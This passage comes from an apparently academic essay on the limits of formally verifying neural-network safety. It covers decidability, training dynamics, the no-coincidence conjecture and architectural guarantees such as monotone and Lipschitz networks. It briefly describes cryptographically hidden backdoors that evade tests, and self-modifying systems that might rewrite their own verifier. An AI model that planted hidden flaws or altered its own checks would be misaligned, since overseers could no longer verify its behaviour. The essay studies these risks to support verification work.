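The difference between undecidability and NP-hardness matters more than Agarwal's wording suggests. Agarwal states the barrier for any non-trivial alignment property over the full input domain, but the hardness proof it relies on concerns linear requirements. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial property of what a program computes, but no similar result holds for NP-hardness. For example, "the output for an all-black image is below 1" is a non-trivial property of a network, and a single run decides it. A builder who faces only NP-hardness can therefore look for requirements and architectures that make the check fast, and can use a quick sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

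### How loops bring undecidability back

A chatbot runs its network many times to produce one answer. On each run the network outputs a piece of text, and the surrounding program adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. This repeats until the network outputs a special piece that ends the answer. Many models first use this loop to write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought. Each run finishes, but nothing in the loop guarantees that the network will ever output the ending piece.

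Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* that a softmax transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any computation a program can. Earlier proofs had relied on less realistic forms of attention. Their proof uses counter machines, simple programs that store whole numbers, add to or subtract from them, and test whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky had shown that such machines can compute anything a computer can. In a simplified version, the transformer writes down each instruction as it carries it out. If the chain so far is "up, up, down, up", the counter is at 3 − 1 = 2. The transformer doesn't have to store this number, because attention can recount the words at every step before the transformer works out the next instruction.

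A transformer of this kind could run any program in its chain of thought and write something harmful only if the program halted. This is the wrapper from the first section with a network in place of the code, so a perfect safety verifier for all such transformers would solve the halting problem.

The result depends on assumptions that real systems don't meet. The chain of thought must be able to grow without limit, all of it must stay within the network's context, and the attention scores must grow with the logarithm of its length. To handle arbitrary inputs, the network also needs information about how far apart words are. Without that information, the class of models that Jiang and colleagues used cannot even recognise palindromes.

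Suppose instead that a model's input is limited to the last thousand pieces of text, and that the same input always produces the same continuation. There are only finitely many possible inputs, so a model that never stops must eventually repeat one, and from then on its output cycles forever. A verifier could therefore determine, in principle, whether the model stops by running it until it either stops or repeats an input. A loop can lead to undecidability only if memory can also grow without limit.

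AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions over many steps, come closer to having such memory because they can save notes in files and run other programs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that even then the computer is finite, with at most 2^M states if it has M bits of memory. They reply that checking it exhaustively would require a much bigger computer, which somebody would have to check too. For an agent with a terabyte disk, M is about eight trillion, so it makes no practical difference here that the problem is decidable in principle.

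### A limit that training cannot remove

Melo and colleagues propose that every AI system should be certain to halt, because a function that judges outputs has nothing to judge if no output ever appears. The simplest way to ensure this is a counter outside the network:

```
def answer(prompt):
    text = prompt
    for step in range(1000):    # limit set before training
        piece = network(text)
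        if piece == END:
            break
        text = text + piece
    return text
```

This program halts because its loop runs at most 1,000 times and each run of the network finishes. This proof doesn't depend on the weights, so training or retraining the network doesn't affect it. Developers of language models already limit the length of answers in this way. If the length of the prompt is also limited, a verifier can decide questions about the whole system by running it on every input.

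Melo and colleagues also suggest some weaker methods, such as penalising a system for running too long by more than it could gain from continuing. If the penalty is only part of the training objective, it makes long runs less likely, but the trained network may still run too long on an input that was not in its training data. A counter in the surrounding program does not depend on what the network has learned.

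The limit must also cover the outermost loop. If a script repeatedly calls `answer` with the previous result as the prompt, every call halts but the process as a whole may not. Melo and colleagues give the same warning about agents built around a language model that is itself certain to halt. They also stress that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, since a program can do a lot of damage in a thousand steps. Even with a limit, the check can be computationally hard. Feng and Stiller constructed a single transformer, with fixed weights, for which it is co-NP-complete to prove that no continuation of a given text leads to a leak within a limited number of steps.

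Such a limit rules out some tasks, since they take longer than any limit people would choose in advance. Melo and colleagues accept that a system that must halt loses some capability. How much it loses depends on the task and the limit, and a limit of a trillion steps would rule out very little that anyone wants done.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also applies his objection about systems that rewrite their own code to Melo and colleagues' halting systems. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one such system, but argues that the guarantee would have to hold for whatever finite system it became next. Certifying a property for all finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and their relations. It shows that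 no procedure can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure.

But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a single procedure that handles every case, while a builder has a particular statement to prove. For example, "every system whose last step clips its output to the range 0 to 1 has an output in that range" holds for finite systems of every size and has a very short proof. The theorem implies that some true statements about all finite systems lack a proof, but not that the statements a builder needs are among them.

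Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem is about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that takes the code of one version of a program and produces the code of the next. Under certain conditions, no procedure can decide which programs keep their safety status under the rule, meaning that the next version is safe exactly if the current one is. The main conditions are that the rule's effect depends only on what the program computes, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and remains so after the rule is applied. Whether a program keeps its safety status is then a non-trivial property of what the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

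From this he concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no procedure can tell whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, "safe" means that a program finishes on every input, and the modification keeps the program's behaviour on the input 0 but makes it run forever on all others. The theorem's conditions hold, yet anyone who knows that the current version is safe can be certain that the next one is not, because the modified program never finishes on the input 1. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, which he takes as known in his conclusion.

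The conclusion is correct for other modifications. Suppose a program is "safe" if it returns 0 on the input 0, and each new version does on the input 0 what the old version did on the input 1. Then we can't infer from the old version's safety whether the new version is safe, and no procedure can predict this for every such self-modifying program.

But a builder may not have to foresee it. Suppose the first version has a proof of safety, and a sound verifier must approve each new version before it replaces the old one. If the verifier rejects a version or returns "unknown", the old one keeps running. Every version that runs is then safe, however long the process continues and whatever the rejected versions would have done.

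Gumbau Mezquita replies that nobody can check the new version before the change, when the decision has to be made, and that checking it afterwards leaves a period in which an unchecked system is already acting. But in his formal set-up, the modification rule is a procedure that outputs the next version's code, so the builder can verify that code before anyone runs it. His proof of the unchecked period assumes a system that starts the new version without waiting for the verdict. Elsewhere he lists waiting as an option that reduces speed and availability, though he says that the repeated checks come with no general guarantee of correctness. A sound verifier by definition approves only correct versions, but the builder has no guarantee that it will ever approve one.

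He also argues that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, and would therefore need a supervisor of its own. His argument assumes that a weaker verifier can only observe how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs. But a verifier that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs without running the network, as the one-line proof about 2.92 · x does. A powerful system could also supply a proof with each new version, and a small program that never changes could check it step by step, since checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one.

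The objection is strongest if the system may also rewrite the verifier. Each proof would then have to show that the new verifier is sound. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system which includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof from the verifier's axioms cannot simply establish that a successor relying on the same axioms is sound. The builder can avoid this by putting the verifier where the system can't change it, just as the step counter sits outside the network. Gumbau Mezquita would call the resulting system narrow, but his definition also makes any model with a fixed context window and a step limit narrow, however capable it is.

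Developers usually modify today's networks by training them further. Each round gives new weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't carry over unless it relied only on the architecture. Every later version belongs to the same decidable class as the first, as long as the architecture, the input length and the step limit stay the same. But a developer who releases new weights every month needs a new proof every month, and for some versions the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find or check.

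## Does gradient descent produce effectively arbitrary networks?

If the usual conjectures hold, every fast and sound verifier fails to approve some safe networks. A developer only has to verify the networks that training returns, though, and those might not be among the hard ones. The opposing view is that a trained network is effectively arbitrary, since nobody chose its weights. "Effectively arbitrary" can mean any of three claims:

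- Reachable: training can arrive at networks that no known verifier settles in reasonable time.
- Typical: most of the networks that training finds are of this kind.
- Indistinguishable: an observer with limited computing time can't tell a good trained network from a bad one, even with all the weights in hand.

Developers can discard a hard network and train again, so hard networks are a serious problem only if gradient descent typically produces them.

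### Can training arrive at the hard cases?

Gradient descent can produce effectively arbitrary networks if someone picks the starting weights for that purpose. Suppose we start with a network that encodes a logical formula, like the networks in the NP-completeness proofs, and train it on examples labeled with its own outputs. The loss is already 0, so the gradient is 0 too, and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

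A fairer test starts from a network that doesn't already contain the answer. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a few randomly drawn examples (just one in their main result). They proved that if some algorithm can learn a family of yes-or-no functions from examples in polynomial time, stochastic gradient descent on a polynomial-size network can learn it about as accurately. The starting network is the same for every function in the family, so the examples alone determine which function it learns. But Abbe and Sandon designed that starting network so that the training steps emulate the learning algorithm, with the examples as its input.

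Abbe and Sandon conclude that nobody can prove limits on deep learning without adding further constraints. So there is no general argument that gradient descent finds only well-behaved networks whatever weights it starts from. The result has much less bearing on ordinary training, which starts from random weights, and they see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with its emulation.

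The universality also disappears when each step averages over many examples. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the target function multiplies ten of them together. Two functions that multiply different sets of inputs agree exactly half the time, even if the sets share nine members, so a nearly correct guess is no better than a random one. Gradient descent moves the network towards higher correlation with the target, but here almost no function the network could move towards correlates with it. Abbe and Sandon measure this by the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the family, which is 1 in 4,950 for products of two inputs out of 100 and about 1 in 17 trillion for products of ten. They proved that gradient descent with large batches of examples and a little noise can learn random products of k inputs in a polynomial number of steps only if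 k stays fixed as the number of inputs grows.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, found the same problem with real-valued inputs. In one example, the network must learn the direction of a wave, cos(2π(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)), from inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In two dimensions, the error score for a model of the same form has one peak, at zero, and two lowest points, at the correct weights and their mirror image. It has no misleading valleys, but almost everywhere else it is so flat that its slope carries almost no information about the wave's direction. Shamir proved that this information shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the wave's frequency grow, whatever network one trains. A small ReLU network can compute a zigzag version of such a wave over any limited range, so gradient descent fails to find good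 weights even though they exist.

Training therefore reaches only some of the networks that an architecture allows. It can still reach networks that are hard to verify, because some functions are easy to learn but hard to prove things about. One such function counts how many of a formula's brackets are true for given values of its variables. With true as 1 and false as 0, the bracket (a or b or not c) equals 1 − c + ac + bc − abc. A ReLU unit with fixed weights can calculate each product, since abc = ReLU(a + b + c − 2). A developer could therefore fix a first layer that contains every product of up to three variables and train only the weights that add them up. With 300 variables, there are about 4.5 million of these weights. Given enough varied examples, the training error has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small steps approaches the correct weights from any start.

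The trained network counts satisfied brackets almost perfectly. As with Wurm's network, a verifier that checks whether the output ever gets close to the total number of brackets must determine whether the formula has a solution. Gradient descent produced this hard-to-verify network without specially chosen starting values for the trained weights, because the data came from a hard puzzle. Training can therefore produce such networks, and whether it does depends on the task as well as the method.

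### Can training arrive at a safe network?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that training can't reach safe networks, because the set of safe networks has zero volume in the space of all possible weights and a training path almost never touches it. If that were true, a sound verifier would have no trained networks to approve.

Simple networks are counterexamples to the zero-volume claim. In the earlier example, where the output of w · x had to stay between −3 and 3, every w between −3 and 3 is safe, which is an interval of length 6. If the network also clips its output to that range, every weight is safe.

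Yao's proof relies on a safety margin, which is roughly the distance from the network's inputs to the boundary where its behaviour becomes unsafe. A network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. The margin changes continuously with the weights, and some small change in the weights will usually reduce it, so Yao infers that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. This inference works only for networks whose margin is exactly ε. If a network's margin is 2ε, continuity implies that a small enough change in the weights can't bring it down to ε, so all the networks close to this one are safe, and together they have positive volume.

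Yao's simulation fits this better than it fits the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 0.01 threshold. Yao presents this as evidence that the set of safe policies has zero volume, but random draws would almost surely never hit such a set. A 1% tolerance is laxer than perfect safety, but Yao maintains that the impossibility also holds for non-zero error rates.

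The further claim that training never reaches the safe set depends on assumptions about where training goes. Yao states them as axioms: the safe set has a dimension lower than n − 1, where n is the number of weights; training starts from a random point; and a generic path doesn't meet a set of such low dimension. The first axiom doesn't follow from the safe set having zero volume. A line drawn across a sheet of paper has zero area, yet a path from one side of the line to the other must cross it. On the sheet, where n = 2, the axiom would require the safe set to have a dimension lower than 1, like a set of isolated points.

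The axiom about generic paths also misdescribes gradient descent, which moves towards lower error. Suppose we train w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ on examples of 3x₁ + 5x₂. The correct weights are a single point in the plane, and a path drawn without regard to that point would almost surely miss it. Gradient descent with small steps gets arbitrarily close to that point from any start, though it may never reach it exactly. Yao could still reasonably worry, without relying on the geometry, that nothing steers training towards the safe set when the error score doesn't measure safety.

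Yao also counts functions. A system with m yes-or-no inputs can compute any of 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions. If only one of them is safe, such as the one that always returns 0, then the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for four inputs and about 1 in 10^308 for ten. Training isn't equally likely to find every function, so this share doesn't tell us how likely training is to find a safe one.

### Does training prefer simple functions?

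Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were 2^128 possible functions. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, and Yao's always-0 function is among the simplest.

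Random weights are only the starting point of training, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, separated the effect of the network from the effect of the data. They varied the strength of the initial preference for simple functions and combined it with how well each function fitted the data. The combination accurately predicted how often stochastic gradient descent would find each function. They also found that the preference for simplicity is just strong enough to cancel out the exponentially greater number of complicated functions.

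Some of the bias towards simplicity comes from the activation function, which developers choose before training. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, calculated how similarly a very wide network with random weights treats two different inputs. For two unrelated inputs, whose correlation is 0, their formula gives a correlation between the values inside a ReLU network of about 0.32 after one layer of activations, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, rising towards 1 with depth. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, the correlation between different inputs shrinks to 0 with depth, and the network behaves more like a random function.

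A simple function need not have a short proof. The Goldbach program from the first section probably returns 0.5 for every input, which is about as simple as a function can be, but nobody has proved that it does. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in Yao's proof that verification is hard, which is sounder than the volume argument. Yao turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. If the formula is true for all inputs, the policy always does the same thing, but proving this is co-NP-complete. In both cases the function is simple, but the verifier has to work with the program or the weights.

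Simplicity could still help a builder indirectly. If a network's function is simple, some short program computes the same function, and that program may be easy to prove things about. The builder would have to find the program and then prove that the network gives the same output on every input. Tegmark proposes deploying the extracted program instead of the network, which would make that proof unnecessary.

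The simple function may also be the wrong one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory which predicts that Bayesian inference sometimes favors a simpler, less accurate model over a more accurate but more complex one. It argues that for a goal as complicated as human values, many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. A verifier would fail to prove such a network safe because the network would be unsafe.

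### Does random noise make hard networks easy?

Another reason for optimism is that the hard networks in complexity proofs have exactly chosen weights, such as 2/3 and −1, whereas training starts from random numbers and ends at values like 2.92. Perhaps any random disturbance to the weights removes the difficulty. That happens with the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm. It is very slow on some specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that it is fast on average after a little random noise is added to the numbers in them. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, measures an algorithm's average running time when random noise is added to a problem chosen by an adversary.

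Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that noise does not rescue exact verification of ReLU networks in this way. Like Wurm's, the proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 per variable. Each bracket of the formula, called a clause, has three entries. An entry's value v is the input itself, or 1 minus the input if the entry contains "not". Each clause gets four ReLU units:

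- Three units, one per entry, calculate ReLU(v − 1/2), and the network multiplies each result by 2/3.
- One unit calculates ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3), and the network subtracts the result.

If every input is 0 or 1, the clause contributes the following to the output:

| True entries in the clause | Added by the first three units | Subtracted by the fourth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
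| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every satisfied clause thus adds exactly 1/3, however many of its entries are true. As in Wurm's network, rounding the inputs to the nearest whole number never lowers the output. The network's maximum output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

If the best choice satisfies all but one of a formula's clauses, the highest output is only 1/3 lower than it would be if the formula had a solution, and noise in thousands of weights could easily hide that difference. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no choice satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. With 960 clauses, the highest output is 320 for the first kind of formula and at most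 288 for the second. The verifier has to decide whether the output ever exceeds 304, the midpoint.

The noise changes every weight by a random amount from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and some rounding follows. For 960 clauses, the network has 3,841 ReLU units, including one spare, and up to 13,444 numbers that the noise can change. Soltanalian bounds how far a change in each number can move the output. Even if all the changes pushed the output in the same direction, they would move it by less than 9 on average, and the output must move by at least 16 for the verdict to change. The probability of a different verdict is below 1 in 10^52.

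Larger networks tolerate the same noise because the gap and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. Soltanalian illustrated this by combining copies of a small network. When every copy contained an unsatisfied clause, the noise level at which the guarantee failed half the time fell only from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. When only one copy contained such a clause, it fell to 0.0000085.

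Suppose a sound and complete verifier were fast on average over the noise, whatever the original network. Someone could then solve logical puzzles by turning a formula into a network, adding noise and running the verifier with a time limit, and the answer would be wrong less than a third of the time. This would put NP within BPP, the class of problems that randomised procedures can solve quickly with a limited chance of error, and most computer scientists believe that NP isn't within BPP.

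Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The noise is random, but it is added to a network that an adversary chose to encode a puzzle, and a disturbance of 0.0005 barely changes that network. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to end up so close to a network of this kind unless the training data contain such a puzzle. The theorem also does not rule out fast verification when a network has few inputs or a special architecture, when few of its units can switch on and off, or when training leaves a wide margin between the outputs and the limit. The paper is a technical report by one author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. However, the central calculation is short enough to check by hand, and it agreed with an independent optimiser's results on 18 random formulas.

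There is thus no proof that trained networks are usually hard to verify, or that they are usually easy. Soltanalian notes that verifier competitions show continuing progress and large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

### Can an observer tell a good network from a bad one?

Two networks could behave identically except that one gives a disastrous answer to a single 64-bit password. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding the password. Reading the weights helps only if the password leaves a trace in them that an observer can find with limited computing. There may be no such trace if a dishonest trainer planted the flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that cryptography can hide some planted flaws from every efficient test.

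The same difficulty might arise in honest training, where nobody is trying to hide anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that, in theory, two quite different mechanisms inside a model could be intractable to tell apart. The center's researchers nevertheless believe that trained networks have explanations, and they have tried to state that belief as a precise conjecture.

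The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. The paper applies this principle to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if each of its operations is, so that one can always recover the input from the output.

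Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- For every C that has the property P(C), there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
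- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit here has, for instance, n² layers of n operations. Each operation is one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits and acts on three randomly assigned bits.

Such a circuit is very unlikely to have the property by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, each of these has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of none at all is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones. The conjecture amounts to saying that every circuit with the property has some structure like this, perhaps far less obvious, and that a short string can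 point it out.

The 99% is essential because if V had to reject every random circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which is unlikely. As it stands, V may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has the property with a probability of about 37%, by the same kind of estimate. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the others. V is therefore not a sound verifier in the terms used here. Its advice strings are evidence that the property is plausible, and the Alignment Research Center compares them to heuristic arguments.

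The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, reported that small circuits with the property in its experiments had very obvious structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits may have little room for structure that is hard to find. A March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. The conjecture may therefore be a stronger claim than it looks from the 99% figure.

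Dunbar and Aaronson took a step from circuits towards neural networks. Calling a network's behaviour a coincidence requires a baseline, meaning a kind of network that has no structure and whose outputs are as good as random. They showed that very wide networks with random weights come close to this, given suitable settings, exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a Gaussian distribution. Tanh meets this condition, and ReLU does only once a constant of about 0.4 is subtracted. Their result is weaker than the one for circuits because it relies on an approximation and the remaining dependence between outputs may shrink only polynomially with the network's size.

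They then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where the property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this version has a problem because too many random networks have the property. For any one input, each output is as likely to be negative as positive, so all n are negative with probability 2^−n, and on average exactly one of the 2^n inputs does this. If the inputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires. A rarer property, such as no input making the first half of the outputs all negative, would avoid the contradiction.

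Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, they would count that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson think we should expect to find some inside AI models.

The conjecture matters for trained networks because their error on the training data is far lower than that of random networks, which would be very surprising if they were random themselves. The Alignment Research Center believes that each network's structure fully explains this, although people might not be able to understand the explanation. It hopes to use such explanations to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, and to estimate the probability of rare disasters. If the conjecture is false, the center might lose faith that neural networks are explainable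 in this sense and change its research direction.

Even if the conjecture is true and extends to trained networks, builders would still lack much of what the construction reply promises. The conjecture implies that the advice exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. An explanation of a low average error also gives little information about a single password. And V can accept a network that lacks the property, so passing V does not guarantee that a network has it.

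Some true statements about a network may have no explanation. Jacob Hilton, also of the center, gives the example of the 1,024 possibilities that can be specified with 10 bits, where each should happen 1% of the time. About ten should happen by luck, and the principle doesn't require a reason for any of these. Similarly, a network might never produce a certain harmful text just because that text is one of an enormous number of possible texts, and there may be no short proof that it never does. The center expects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

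In 2025 the Alignment Research Center moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. If it succeeds, someone could study a network's weights and estimate how often it fails more accurately than by running it on random inputs for the same computing time. Such an estimate could be very useful for a network whose safety depends partly on luck, but it would not be a proof.

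## What can be guaranteed whatever weights training finds?

Designers can finish a proof before training starts if they choose an architecture that guarantees the property they want for every setting of the weights, as with the clipped version of w · x. Such a proof, called an architectural guarantee, is the closest counterpart in machine learning to Dijkstra's method.

Write f(w, x) for the output of an architecture f with weights w on an input x, and let P be the property. The two kinds of proof differ in one word:

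- An architectural guarantee states that, for *every* w and every x, the output f(w, x) has the property P.
- A proof about a finished network states that, for every x, f(w, x) has the property P, where w is the *one* setting that training returned.

An architectural guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, even one chosen by an attacker. But this means that a single bad setting rules out the guarantee, even if training would never come near it. Designers must therefore either guarantee only weak properties or change the architecture to exclude the bad settings, which may also exclude some good networks.

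### Bounded outputs

Clipping a network's output to the range from 0 to 1 is the simplest example of a guarantee that holds for any weights. A common alternative is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's raw output. Since e^(−z) is positive for every number z, the denominator is greater than 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights are. Melo and colleagues point out that a network that scores images as cat or not cat needs such a function even if its training data contain only the numbers 0 and 1, because nothing else stops it from returning 1.3 for a new image.

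If all the right answers lie in the range, bounding the output doesn't exclude any good network, though it can slow training. Clipping has a slope of 0 outside the range, so an example with a raw output of 5 and a target of 0 gives gradient descent no direction in which to improve. The sigmoid's slope is never 0, but at a raw output of 10 it is only about 0.00005.

The proof also assumes that the network returns a number. On a real computer, very large weights can make a sum overflow, and the result may be NaN ("not a number"), which some clipping functions return unchanged.

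### Monotone networks

A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. Wurm proved that checking this for a trained network is co-NP-complete. The lender can easily guarantee it before training, though, by allowing only weights that are zero or positive and activation functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. Suppose one applicant's inputs are all at least as high as another's. Every unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by non-negative weights, so its sum is at least as high for the first applicant, and so is its activation. The same argument applies to every later layer, including the output.

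Gradient descent does not by itself keep weights from becoming negative. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses a standard solution, in which the network computes with the absolute values of its weights and training can change the weights freely. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) instead resets negative weights to zero, or close to zero, after each training step.

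The restriction excludes some networks that are monotone anyway, since two negative weights in a row can cancel out. With the ReLU, some of these networks compute functions that no allowed network can. A non-negative sum of convex functions (those whose graph never bends downwards) is convex, and applying a ReLU keeps it convex, so every allowed network computes a convex function. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives this as the reason the oldest design generally fails.

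Suppose a score should rise with income up to 1 and then stay constant, so that incomes of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 0, 1 and 1. A network of this kind computes a convex function, so its score at 1 is at most the average of its scores at 0 and 2. The correct scores at 0 and 2 average 0.5, but the correct score at 1 is 1. The network must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the three incomes, however many units it has.

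The fix is to let some units use a flipped activation, −ReLU(−z), which equals z when z is negative and 0 otherwise. This function never decreases either, so the proof still works, and the network can now compute the score above as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With such units added, monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces an earlier solution, a network that takes the largest of several minimums, to 1997.

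Monotone networks still have drawbacks. Mikulincer and Reichman found in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) that depth matters differently for monotone networks than for others, and limiting the number of layers reduces what they can express. Activations that level off at both ends also provide enough flexibility, but with poor starting weights their slopes can become too small for training (*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2025).

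Designers may want to loosen the restriction to get better results. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* describes a variant that constrains training less and accepts minor violations. That may be sensible engineering, but the proof no longer applies to the resulting network.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

Many image classifiers change their answer when somebody alters an image too slightly for people to notice. Designers can prevent this by limiting how much a network amplifies changes to its input. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L · d. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most six. A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz, however many layers it has.

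The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so the difficulty lies in the layers that multiply inputs by weights. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, survey ten years of solutions. One of them is easy to see in two dimensions. Let the layer have a single trainable number a, and let it rotate its two inputs by the angle a:

- first output: x₁ cos a − x₂ sin a
- second output: x₁ sin a + x₂ cos a

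A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz whatever value gradient descent gives the parameter a. In higher dimensions, a formula based on the matrix exponential turns any square table of trainable numbers into a distance-preserving layer.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives an image a score of 2.1 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", its second choice. Changing the image by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most d. In the worst case, the cat score falls by d/√2 and the dog score rises by d/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · d. The answer can't change until d reaches 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. For a classifier with Lipschitz constant L, this certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L, and it can be calculated from a single run of the network.

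The architecture guarantees the value of L for all weights, but the gap depends on the weights. A network that gives every class almost the same score has correct but nearly useless certificates, so developers must also train for large gaps. A large gap isn't enough if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small photograph. The ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 can close it, while the 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

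In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion weights. The table gives the best results on four standard image collections. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change to the image within a distance of 36/255 alters the answer.

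| Images | Classes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Unconstrained networks classify well over 80% of ImageNet images correctly, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. It also covers only tiny changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 36/255 changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step (out of 255). At a distance of 1, about two thirds of a step per value, Hu and colleagues reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Still, certified accuracy kept rising as the networks grew, whereas earlier designs had stopped improving.

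LipNeXt's guarantee is a theorem about its training procedure, not strictly about its architecture. Training starts with distance-preserving layers and changes them only in ways that keep them distance-preserving. To save time, the procedure approximates each change and corrects the accumulated errors once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues note that whether the limit is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

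The guarantee also holds only for the chosen measure of distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 36/255. When attackers could change every value in the image by up to 8 brightness steps, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. People would barely notice such a change, but it can be twelve times as large as the certified distance. Even within the certified distance, the proof shows only that the answer is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog will make the same mistake on every nearby image.

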